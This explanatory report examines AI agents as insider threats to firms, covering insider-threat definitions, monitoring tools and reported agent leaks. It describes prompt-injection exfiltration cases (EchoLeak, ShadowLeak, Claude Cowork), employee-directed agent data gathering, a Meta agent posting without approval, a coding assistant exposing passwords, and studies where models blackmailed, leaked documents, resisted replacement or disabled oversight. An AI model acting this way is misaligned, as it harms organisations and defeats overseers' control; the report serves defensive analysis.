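# Detecting Data Exfiltration by AI Agents Inside Firms, and Why Monitors for It Are Scarce

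## Why is an AI agent compared with an insider?

An insider is anyone or anything with authorised access to an organisation's data or systems that can misuse that access, knowingly or not. Security teams developed the idea for employees, contractors and suppliers, and researchers and some practitioners now apply it to AI agents as well. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses actions that tools carry out. Firms let agents read customer databases, mail and source code, and many agents can also send data out. The worry is exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data to a place the organisation does not control.

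Suppose an account manager asks an agent to prepare a report on one customer. The agent searches the customer database, opens several thousand records, writes a summary and emails a file to an address outside the firm. Each step is a tool call, an action the agent takes through a connected program. The agent has no login of its own here. It uses delegated credentials, a person's login or access token that lets it act on their behalf, so the database and mail server log its actions under the account manager's name.

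A security analyst who sees only the email cannot tell whether it was a leak. The address might belong to the customer, an auditor or a stranger. The analyst needs the wording of the request to see whether it called for thousands of records or one. The analyst also needs to know what the agent read before it picked the address, because that material may have contained a prompt injection, which is planted text that an agent treats as an instruction. Most of this information is in the activity record, if the firm keeps one, which is the ordered log of the agent's instructions, tool calls, results and, where available, written reasoning. A monitor, a system that examines an agent's activity and raises an alarm or stops an action, has to work from the same material, often before the email goes out.

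### The official definitions

The main American definitions of insider threat are based on authorised access and harm, and none requires intent. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the executive order that created the task force and the federal policy that followed a year later. That policy defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource, and the insider threat as the threat that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security.

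The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insider threats for organisations of any kind. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, and one of its examples of an accident is an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. CERT, the security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also includes unintentional acts. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) refers to an individual who uses access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that could hurt the organisation.

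Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted this view later. Until 2023 it defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. Since May 2023 the term has covered anyone who has or had authorised access or knowledge. NPSA explained that its research had traced harm to unintentional as well as deliberate acts, and that the old definition conflated the whole workforce with the few members who become a threat.

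An AI agent with a working login has authorised access, and a leaked customer file does harm, so nobody has to settle whether a language model can intend anything. The obstacle to calling the agent an insider is that all of these definitions refer to a "person" or an "individual".

### Four causes of a leak

The same outgoing email can have four quite different causes, and each leaves its evidence in a different place.

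A plain mistake by the agent is the closest match to CISA's example of a mistyped address. The agent might attach the full export instead of the summary, or pick the wrong one of two contacts with similar names. Its instructions are not malicious and its reasoning reads like an honest attempt at the task, so a monitor that looks for signs of deceit will let the email through. To catch the mistake, a monitor has to compare the file and the recipient with what the task needed.

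With prompt injection, an outsider plants the instruction in a web page, an email or a shared document, and never has to log in. The agent is like an employee tricked by a fraudster. The explanation for the outside address is in a document the agent opened, not in the account manager's request. A log of tool calls without their results would omit that document's contents, so the monitor needs to see what the agent read as well as what it did.

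A dishonest employee can tell the agent to collect the records and send them. Every action then matches the instruction, so a monitor that checks only whether the agent follows instructions does not flag anything. Investigators need to check whether the employee's job calls for these records and how the employee has behaved before. Insider-threat teams do this routinely, and they can do it here if they can read the instructions. Delegated credentials help because the trail leads to the right employee, whereas in the other three cases it leads to someone who may have done nothing wrong.

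The remaining cause is a misaligned action, in which an AI pursues a goal its developer or user did not intend, without an outside attacker. Neither the request nor any document explains the action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect it, because the agent behaves well under evaluation and departs from its task only later. This is true by the survey's own definition, so it does not measure how often tests fail, and a test can still catch a misaligned model that misbehaves during testing. But passing a test does not justify leaving the agent unmonitored afterwards, and a monitor cannot rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

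The causes can also combine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checks a written safety case about a scheming AI, one that deceives people in pursuit of its own aims, against NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The safety case had not covered the risk that an AI influences employees for the worse or opens the company's systems to an outside actor. The paper adds that the scheming routes may never occur if an agent has no motivation. A firm that builds its monitor around scheming alone could therefore miss more ordinary leaks.

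### The case for treating AI models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest version of the comparison. It came out in June 2026 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, a US policy group. The paper reduces the official definitions to two elements: an insider has authorised access, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. It then argues that AI models in government now meet both.

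To show that AI models have an insider's access, the memorandum notes that the US Department of War has put them on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle classified data, and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. It also lists harmful actions by models in research settings, where they have covertly reported information to outsiders, blackmailed the people in charge of them, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves to outside systems. Some also tried to reach restricted tools or switch off oversight, which would make the other actions harder to catch. Models can also cause a "spill", the government's word for an accidental disclosure. The memorandum concludes that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff.

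Its second claim is that insider-threat programmes may not cover AI models, because most of the laws and policies behind them refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap could make models a greater risk than human insiders, whom existing programmes already try to catch. They want the government to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and add controls for models that testing and monitoring miss. They also want written rules on which behaviours lead to a model losing its access.

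The claim that an AI agent is "functionally" like an insider holds to the extent that a leaked file does the same damage whoever sent it. This does not show that a model is as likely to leak as an employee, or that the same methods would catch it. The paper acknowledges that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment, and several of the tests it cites are Apollo's own.

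The claim about coverage is better supported, because anyone can check the wording. The National Insider Threat Task Force still tells agencies, in its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), to build their programmes with the offices that hold information on employees' background, conduct and activities. CISA revised its mitigation guide on 9 September 2026, three months after the memorandum, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Security executives quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) thought this too narrow. One of them, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint, would count AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. SailPoint sells products for managing their identities, so Booth has a commercial interest in the wider definition.

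However, a gap in the wording does not always weaken protection. These policies bind federal agencies and their contractors, and an ordinary firm can monitor its agents regardless. Even in government, the rules on monitoring user activity cover an agent that works under a user's login, although the log may not show that an agent was at work.

### Vetting and monitoring an AI insider

Paul Martin, a former head of the British body that became NPSA, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute had made a similar proposal in January 2025. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, defines a human insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. According to the commentary, the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". "Betrayal" is an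 odd word for a mistake, and the phrasing is close to the one NPSA had dropped. In a longer paper, Martin and Mercer deal with this by treating intention as a matter of degree, so that unwitting insiders count too.

The commentary divides protective measures into pre-trust measures, which apply before an organisation grants access, and in-trust measures, which apply afterwards. Both depend on foundations such as governance. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) considers how these measures would apply to an AI system. Before access is granted, the model card, a developer's description of a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a rough CV. Evaluations of honesty could replace some of the vetting, and a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. The usual checks on identity, debts and criminal associates have no direct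 equivalent.

Once an agent has access, the paper proposes adapting tools that firms already use to monitor staff. Behaviour analytics tools learn normal activity and score departures from it, while data loss prevention tools inspect data for sensitive content. The paper also suggests having models from different vendors check each other's output, much as colleagues notice when someone is behaving strangely.

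Most known human insiders turned against their employers after they joined. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe how an AI system might also change after deployment. New data might alter its behaviour, well-meaning developers might gradually edit its instructions, or an attacker might interfere with it. A check at the point of purchase would miss these changes, which favours in-trust measures, those applied while the system is in use.

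The paper offers an analogy and some practical suggestions, but it doesn't test any of the measures on an agent. It also acknowledges that personnel security is an immature discipline, and that many of its practices have only limited evidence behind them, even when used on people.

### How far the comparison holds

Much of the information that an insider-threat programme has about a person does not exist for an agent. The federal policy gives programmes access to financial disclosures, travel records, reports of foreign contacts, polygraph results, payroll and disciplinary files. CERT's research draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, and it tracks the stresses and worrying behaviour that came before. An agent has no career grievances and no debts that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. It does not fear prosecution, so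 the warning banners and signed monitoring agreements that the policy requires for cleared staff cannot deter it. Martin and Mercer would aim deterrence at the outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an AI insider. Deterrence should also still work on the employee who gives an agent its orders.

That leaves the agent's activity, where the defender is better placed than with staff. A firm can log every tool call an agent makes and require approval for any of them. It can also run the same test on an agent thousands of times, which no employee would tolerate. The federal policy requires agencies to consult lawyers and civil-liberties and privacy officials about programmes that monitor their staff. An agent has no privacy of its own, although its activity record will contain the personal data of staff and customers.

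Outside experts also see room for progress in restricting agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank work in AI security, and they ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell agent oversight or security testing.

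Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because AI systems take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. They may be right, but they were writing when hardly any cases were known, and close logging makes AI insiders easier to find. However, firms deploy agents because they process large volumes of data quickly, so an agent will tend to reach far more data than the employee it works for, which makes the defender's job harder.

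A firm hires people one at a time, each with different weaknesses, but it can start a thousand copies of an agent in a morning, all with the same model and instructions. A planted document that fools one copy may fool the rest before anyone has read the first alarm. Uniformity also makes repair easier, because a weakness that testers find in one copy probably exists in all of them, and the firm can correct the instructions or withdraw the access of every copy at once.

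## How do insider-threat teams catch employees who take data?

Firms catch employees who take data by comparing computer logs of what a person's account did with what the firm knows about the person from managers and personnel files. Different departments normally hold this information, so many firms set up a team that can bring it together.

### Who is on the team

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) is a trade body for American banks, brokers and asset managers. Its *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024) describes a small team that monitors and investigates, and a separate working group of senior staff that oversees it. About 35 per cent of the firms in SIFMA's survey run the programme mainly from information security. Legal and human resources take part at 81 per cent of firms, compliance at 73 per cent and privacy at 70 per cent.

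HR knows who has resigned, who has changed jobs and who is in dispute with a manager. IT can pull the logs, and physical security holds badge records and video. Lawyers decide what the team may look at and make sure a court could use the evidence. Line managers know what an employee's work requires, which the logs don't show. In SIFMA's example of departments working alone, an employee angrily confronts a supervisor, HR watches for another quarrel, and nobody checks what the employee is doing on the network.

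CISA's revised guide similarly recommends a group with members from physical security, HR, IT, legal and privacy, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). In January, the agency had already published separate guidance on forming such a team. It wrote that guidance for critical infrastructure, but the guidance is also relevant to other organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026).

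Large firms also have a security operations centre, whose analysts watch networks and devices for attacks, and often a data-protection team, which runs the tools that stop sensitive files from leaving. Both can miss an employee who steals data. The operations centre looks mainly for hostile programs and stolen logins, so it can overlook an employee who opens a permitted file with their own password. The data-protection team may learn that a confidential file went out without knowing that the sender starts at a competitor next month. The insider-threat team takes alerts from both and investigates the person behind the account.

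The investigators and the suspect also work for the same employer. In CERT's guide, Gardner and colleagues warn that an allegation can ruin an employee's career even after the team clears them. They suggest that many departments contribute data but only a small core team analyses it. If the team needs one accountant's login times, it should request logs for both the accounting department and another department, so the request does not reveal the suspect.

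CERT's researchers also looked at where these teams sit in the organisation. Programmes under HR tended to focus on managing people, and those under IT on tools and data. Programmes that reported directly to the head of the organisation had the fewest difficulties. CERT drew these findings from observing various organisations, not from a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the common choice to place teams under information security has a drawback.

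### Assets, access and logs

A team cannot watch everything, so the firm first lists its critical assets, the information and systems whose loss would do serious damage. Under CERT's method, the firm starts with each important service, then identifies the processes behind it and the assets those processes need. For every asset, the firm records who has access, how they obtained it and what harm its loss would cause. Managers tend to rate their own assets as the most important, so Gardner and colleagues recommend that a group rank the assets by comparing two at a time, giving each a score and adding up the scores.

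The firm then limits access to the people who need it, a principle that security staff call least privilege. This takes constant upkeep, because employees who change roles often keep their old access. Some of CERT's theft cases involved salespeople who had unnecessary access to products still under development. Tight limits prevent some thefts and make others easier to detect, since a failed attempt to open a forbidden file is a clearer warning than the use of a permitted one.

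Teams next collect logs, in which each entry should show who did what, when, on which machine and whether it worked. CERT lists 25 technical sources, including email, file access, web traffic, printers and removable drives, and 15 others, such as travel reports, performance reviews and badge records. Collecting all of them is expensive, so Gardner and colleagues would start with the sources relevant to the critical assets. Many firms send their logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores them together and runs rules across them.

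CERT's incident counts suggest where to look: data left by email in 141 incidents, on removable media in 90, on paper in 80, over the web in 61 and by word of mouth in 42. Software can inspect an email or a web upload, and a print server can log a large print job, but file-inspection tools can't detect data shared in conversation.

### How data loss prevention inspects content

Before a data loss prevention (DLP) tool can inspect a file or message, an administrator has to use patterns, fingerprints or labels to describe the material that should stay inside the firm.

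Pattern matching works well for data with a fixed format. A rule for payment cards might look for 16 digits in a row and then run a checksum, a short calculation that every valid card number passes. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the checksum rules out most order and serial numbers of the same length. The rule can also set a minimum count, so that it blocks a table of 500 card numbers but allows an email with one.

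A design specification has no fixed format, but the tool can fingerprint it. The tool divides the text into short, overlapping runs of words and converts each run to a number, called a hash, using a calculation that always gives the same result for the same words. It stores these hashes and later compares them with the hashes of outgoing files. If the specification yields 400 hashes and an outgoing email contains 80 of them, the email includes about a fifth of the specification. That is enough to trigger a rule set at 10 per cent, even if the sender pasted the text into a new document. Thorough rewording changes the hashes, so the tool no longer finds a match.

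Classification labels are simpler. An author or an automatic scanner marks a file "confidential", and the DLP tool reads that mark from the file's properties without analysing the content. Labels also work for drawings and recordings, which are hard to describe with patterns, but a tool that relies on labels alone will miss any file that nobody labelled.

The tool can apply these checks only where it has access to the data. Software on a laptop inspects files being sent to a printer or USB drive, a mail gateway inspects messages and attachments, and a web proxy, the server through which staff reach the internet, inspects uploads. Other scanners search file servers and cloud storage for sensitive material stored in the wrong place. A firm with a mail gateway but no laptop software would miss files copied to a USB drive.

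When the tool finds a match, it might record the event, warn the sender, ask for a reason, hold the file for approval or block it, depending on the firm's policy. Firms are cautious about blocking because a flagged file may be on its way to a customer who paid for it. The tool cannot find a match in an archive it cannot open, so a firm may choose to send unreadable files for review.

### How behaviour analytics scores a person

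Behaviour analytics tools, often called UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics), monitor accounts instead of files. They do not need a description of the sensitive data, so they can detect the theft of a file that nobody labelled.

The tool first builds a baseline, a record of normal activity that it compares with new activity. For each account, it might count the files opened, data sent out, hours worked and servers contacted over several weeks or months. Gardner and colleagues warn that a temporary surge can distort a short baseline, while a long one is more likely to include malicious behaviour. They suggest methods that account for daily, weekly or monthly cycles where activity follows them.

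The tool then compares the person with a peer group, such as colleagues with the same job title or in the same department. In one of CERT's cases, a financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. His employer noticed the unusual hours but thought he was working hard. Over two years he sold more than two million records. A tool that compared him only with his own past could have learned to treat the Sunday downloads as normal, but comparing him with other analysts could still have flagged him.

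A simple way to measure the difference is a deviation score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the average in the baseline, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. Suppose an engineer normally downloads 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 20. One day she downloads 400:

z = (400 − 40) / 20 = 18

The engineer's 400 files are 18 standard deviations above her average. A colleague might also average 40 files but occasionally collect hundreds for a product release, which could raise the standard deviation to 120. For that colleague, 400 files would be only 3 standard deviations above average, so the same tenfold increase could be fairly routine. If the engineer's team averages 60 files a day with a standard deviation of 45, she is about 7.6 standard deviations above the team's average.

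These scores are hard to convert into probabilities. If daily file counts followed a bell curve, a score of 18 would practically never occur. But innocent work can produce very high scores, such as when someone sets up a new laptop and copies an entire project. Some tools reduce the problem by taking logarithms or by ranking each day against the person's history.

Finally, the tool combines several signals into one risk score:

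R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a signal's strength, from 0 to 1, and each w is the number of points the firm assigns to that signal. The total helps analysts decide which case to open first. A score of 90 out of 100 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of theft, and because theft is rare, most employees in a busy queue may be honest. Related signals can also inflate the total. For example, the engineer's two deviation scores both come from the same 400 downloads.

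### An engineer who has resigned

Suppose the engineer gave notice on Monday and HR entered it in the personnel system. On Thursday she downloads the 400 files, packs them into an archive and uploads it to a cloud storage site. The firm's tools add up the signals with invented but plausible weights:

| Signal | Points | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads far above her own baseline | 25 of 25 | Which files she took and whether they belong to her projects |
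| Downloads far above her team's | 15 of 15 | Whether a release, an audit or a new laptop explains the volume |
| Upload to a site she has not used before | 20 of 20 | Whether the storage account belongs to the firm, a customer or her |
| Large archive | 10 of 10 | What the laptop's log shows about its contents |
| DLP match | 0 of 10 | Whether the tool was able to open the archive |
| Resignation on record | 20 of 20 | Her leaving date, her next employer and the agreements she signed |

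The total is 90. Without the HR entry it would be 70, and if the firm opens same-day cases only for totals of 80 or above, analysts might not review the archive until after she had left.

Triage, the quick first review of an alarm, begins with a search for an innocent explanation. SIFMA advises the analyst to consult the full insider-threat team only if that search fails, and to avoid alerting the employee or the manager at this stage. If an engineer is preparing files for her successor, for example, her manager is the person most likely to know, but the analyst can't ask. The analyst has to look for evidence of the handover elsewhere, perhaps in the project plan or the help-desk tickets.

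Her resignation gives her a reason to take designs if she is joining a competitor, but it also gives her a reason to organise files for a colleague or copy personal photographs from her work laptop. Where the files go helps to separate these cases. Handover files should end up in a company folder, so an upload of design files to her personal account would be hard to explain. HR information can also lower suspicion. If she had joined the team that week, she might have made the 400 downloads to read up on the project.

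CERT's data gives some support for watching departing employees. CERT recorded termination as a stress before or around 375 incidents, resignation for 245, and an internal job change for 55. However, these counts include only people who got caught. CERT has no matching count of honest employees who left, so the figures do not show how likely a particular departing employee is to steal.

If the team rules out the innocent explanations, it widens the investigation. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity on either side of a departure, and 90 days if the data exists. The investigators would check whether the engineer's downloads began before she gave notice, and whether she also emailed files, printed them or copied them to a drive. They need legal advice throughout to preserve the evidence and to comply with privacy law's limits on monitoring staff.

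The firm should decide before an incident who can order a response. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) tells organisations to plan for this when they form their threat management team. In the engineer's case, the firm might close her remote access, recover the laptop, ask her to return the files and remind her of her confidentiality agreement. Security Today reports that the revised CISA guide recommends removing a departing employee's access according to the risk and preventing unescorted visits afterwards. If the upload turns out to be a mistake, a conversation and some training may be enough. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* describes prevention and the protection of people as the ultimate goals, so a team can succeed without anyone going to court.

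### A scientist who copied 500 documents

One of the cases in CERT's guide closely resembles the engineer's. An unnamed senior research scientist at a chemical manufacturer worked on a multimillion-dollar project on chemicals for making a new kind of electronics. Within a month of giving notice, he sent a description of the chemical procedure to his email account at the outside organisation that stood to benefit.

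He also repeatedly asked to transfer data from his laptop to his employer's foreign branch. The company told him each time he needed approval. He then asked the IT department how to make the transfer and falsely claimed he had permission.

Before he left, the company forensically examined his laptop, its standard procedure for employees who were transferring. The day after he got it back, he came in early and copied more than 500 documents to an external drive. A few days later the company confronted him about the downloads and his connection to the other organisation. He admitted copying the documents, which he described as reference material, and denied everything else. Investigators later found that he had put them on his personal computer. They also found evidence that he had sent information to a personal email account.

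Gardner and colleagues do not say which record prompted the confrontation. The employer knew about the resignation and the refused transfer requests, and it found out about the early-morning copying within days. Each of these has an innocent explanation, since a scientist may want to keep reference material and a company often has good reasons to move data between branches. It was much harder to explain why someone about to leave would lie about having permission and then copy 500 documents to a drive.

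The forensic examination came before the largest copy, so the company needed to keep watching after it returned the laptop. According to the guide, the company detected the incident before the information could reach the other organisation. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure he had already emailed there. Email was also the most common route in CERT's own count.

### What the Ponemon figures measure

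The usual source for costs and response times is an annual survey by the Ponemon Institute. Its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents and draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations, all of which had had at least one material insider incident. It puts the average yearly cost at $19.5 million per organisation and the average time to contain an incident at 67 days, down from 81 a year earlier. Only 13 per cent of incidents took less than 30 days to contain.

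Ponemon attributes 53 per cent of these incidents to negligence, 27 per cent to malicious insiders and 20 per cent to outsiders who stole someone's login. Employees who took data on purpose are only part of the 27 per cent, which also includes people who misused their access in other ways. The $19.5 million is a poor estimate of the cost of data theft because $10.3 million of it comes from negligence.

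Ponemon's total of 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations works out to about 21 per organisation, but its averages for the three categories add up to 25.4. Ponemon does not explain the difference in its published summary.

DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. Ponemon reports that behaviour analytics, the kind of product DTEX offers, saves an average of $5.1 million. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* adds that 63 per cent of the organisations have a formal programme, and that those with one avoid an average of seven incidents a year. DTEX's chief technology officer, Raj Koo, credits the fall from 81 to 67 days to combining monitoring with staff education. The survey cannot establish that, because organisations with a programme may differ from the rest in size, budget or caution, and the organisations surveyed have changed over the years.

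Other guidance relies on the same research. SIFMA quotes the 2023 edition by name. According to Security Today, the revised CISA guide cites an average containment time of 81 days, which matches Ponemon's figure for 2024. These documents seem to share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

The study provides very little evidence about theft that nobody noticed. Ponemon selected organisations that already knew of an incident, so its costs and containment times cover only the incidents they found. An organisation with poor monitoring may report few incidents, and better monitoring may increase the number reported even if theft is falling. The share of organisations with more than 20 incidents a year rose from 57 to 68 per cent, which could reflect more incidents, better detection or a different sample.

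CERT's court cases are an even more selective sample, since someone had to detect each theft, identify the culprit and win in court. Neither source shows what share of thefts insider-threat teams catch. A firm could better estimate its own rate by having trusted employees copy harmless marked files and counting how many copies raised an alarm.

### What the method assumes

Insider-threat teams rely on several assumptions about the people they watch. The most basic is that only one person uses each account, so the team attributes any activity logged under an account to its owner. Stolen logins already break this assumption, and so does an AI agent that works with an employee's credentials, because the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's account.

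The method also depends on people working at human speed. A person needs time to find, open and copy files, so a sudden burst of downloads stands out, and a review after a few days can still prevent harm. But an agent can open thousands of files in minutes during an ordinary task.

Behaviour analytics also needs stable habits. An accountant's work in March is a reasonable guide to their work in April, as long as the tool allows for the end of the financial year. Past work is a weaker guide when someone changes jobs, and weaker still for an agent whose activity depends on what its user asks for that day.

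Teams also look for signs of motive, such as resignations, money problems and quarrels, to help them decide which of many odd downloads deserve attention. HR can supply this information from the file it keeps on every employee, but it has no such file on an AI agent.

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools rely on data keeping its form. They recognise card numbers by their format, and they can match a stolen specification to the original's fingerprint only if the two share enough wording. Employees have always been able to describe a secret in their own words, and CERT's records include 42 incidents of spoken disclosure, but few employees could reword a thousand documents. An agent can do so as part of its normal work, because firms routinely ask agents to summarise, translate and rewrite what they read.

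## Have AI agents taken data out of organisations?

Yes, although few cases are public. The clearest come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose agents in 2026 published an internal research result, copied a secret key to an outside site and took data from another company. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who planted an instruction, or played a dishonest employee, to see whether an agent would hand over data. These tests show that such leaks can happen, but they are not cases of firms actually losing data this way.

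In some widely reported "leaks", an agent exposed data to the wrong colleagues, but the data never left the organisation. Such exposure can be serious, but it is not exfiltration.

### Planted instructions

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known example of prompt injection against an office assistant. Copilot answers employees' questions using their firm's mail and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions, collect other data and put it into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to click on anything.

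Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, the material the model is given when it answers. This included the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Aim Labs says Copilot's default settings left most customers open to the attack.

The researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to both records, an attacker needed no account and no help from the user.

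EchoLeak has been demonstrated but, as far as anyone knows, never used in an attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Aim Labs, which sells a product that it says blocks this kind of attack, makes the stronger claim that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service, so it can look for past attacks better than its customers can, but failing to find any doesn't prove there were none.

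A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches many sources and writes a report. The researchers connected it to a Gmail inbox and sent that inbox an email with hidden instructions. The agent found sensitive data in the inbox and sent it to a web address the researchers controlled. They repeated the test and reported success every time. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the transfer might not appear in the user's browser or the firm's own computer logs.

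The best-documented case of 2026 involves Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that does office work on a user's computer. In January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that a malicious document could make Cowork send the user's files to someone else's account without asking for further approval. The weakness already existed in another part of Claude, and Anthropic released Cowork without fixing it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was restricting the agent's access to files. This too was a demonstration using test files.

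Researchers have kept finding such weaknesses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude's browser extension and the memory that some agents carry from one task to the next. Developers can repair each flaw once they know about it, as Microsoft did, but the pace of discovery suggests that firms should expect more of them.

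### Employees who direct an agent

The main evidence on dishonest employees is two simulations from mid-2026 by DTEX, the insider-risk company that sponsored the Ponemon survey. *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes how DTEX staff controlled Cowork with Dispatch, a phone app that sends instructions to the agent on a desktop computer.

In the first test, they asked for information from Salesforce, which many firms use to keep customer and sales records. Cowork opened Salesforce in the browser, where the employee was already logged in, and had Salesforce's own AI agent summarise the sales the firm was at risk of losing. It then pasted the summary into a draft email in Outlook. The test stopped there, so no data went to an outside recipient.

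In the second test, Cowork gathered selected files into an archive and sent it from the computer to Anthropic's file service. Whether this would count as exfiltration at a real firm depends on whether the firm had approved that service for those files.

CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reported that the researchers used simple prompts and did not need a software flaw. The agent used access that the employee already had. CyberScoop wrote that the researchers spent 10 to 30 minutes preparing to remove the data, but in DTEX's own account the whole activity took 24 minutes in the first test and 10 in the second.

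DTEX concludes that an agent controlled by phone can find data, collect it, send it out and hide the evidence in under half an hour. The two published tests support only part of this, because the first did not send anything and neither included an attempt to hide the evidence. They also lack a comparison with a person working alone. An employee who knows Salesforce might copy a summary into an email in less than 24 minutes. The agent's advantage is that the employee can start the job from a phone and do something else while it runs.

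Alex Desmond, DTEX's director of insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that such work had taken a couple of hours six months earlier. Desmond also worried about North Korean workers who take IT jobs at Western firms under false identities, because an employer might give them an agent along with their login. The danger is plausible, but Desmond gave no example of it happening.

The advisory recommends DTEX's own monitoring software, and DTEX also ran Cowork through similar tasks to find out how much its sensor could record. DTEX has a commercial interest in the result, but any firm with Cowork could repeat the tests. They show what an agent can do when someone asks, but not that employees are making such requests.

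### Mistakes

In March 2026 an internal AI agent at Meta set off a serious security alert. The Information first reported the incident after seeing internal messages and an incident report, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it.

An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, and some engineers could then see company and user data they had no permission to see.

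The access lasted nearly two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. On that account, the data was exposed within the company but not exfiltrated.

The agent, which headlines called "rogue", posted without permission, but nothing in the published account suggests that it was trying to expose data. An employee made the change that exposed the data. Meta's report also mentioned other, unspecified contributing issues, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. A monitor that checked the agent's post for sensitive data would probably have found only technical advice. To prevent the exposure, Meta would have needed to stop the unapproved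 post or check the employee's later change.

A more ordinary mistake appeared in November. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed working passwords and access tokens for an HR system. The assistant had read whole configuration files over ten sessions. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with the name of a security product, NordLayer's AI Scout, so the account may come from a vendor.

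Passwords are a small amount of data, but they can give access to much more. An employee doing the same review would probably have asked a colleague for the missing file, while the assistant took whatever would let it continue. The assistant had a legitimate task and permission to read the files, so neither the request nor the access would have looked suspicious.

### Simulated corporate espionage

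Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, did more than any other experiment to popularise the idea of an AI insider. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, or that it had changed direction and no longer shared their goal. In the espionage version, a model could leak confidential documents to a rival company whose aims matched its assigned goal.

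Models from every developer tested behaved like malicious insiders in at least some runs, blackmailing an executive or leaking documents. Direct instructions not to blackmail or leak reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers had invented the firms, staff and documents, so no real company lost anything.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers acknowledged much of this. They had removed other options, so that a model had to either fail at its goal or do harm. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have made the harmful option look like the expected next step in a story. In a real company, those facts would be scattered among thousands of dull emails. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The leak rates therefore measure how models respond to these scenarios, and a firm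 cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents will leak data.

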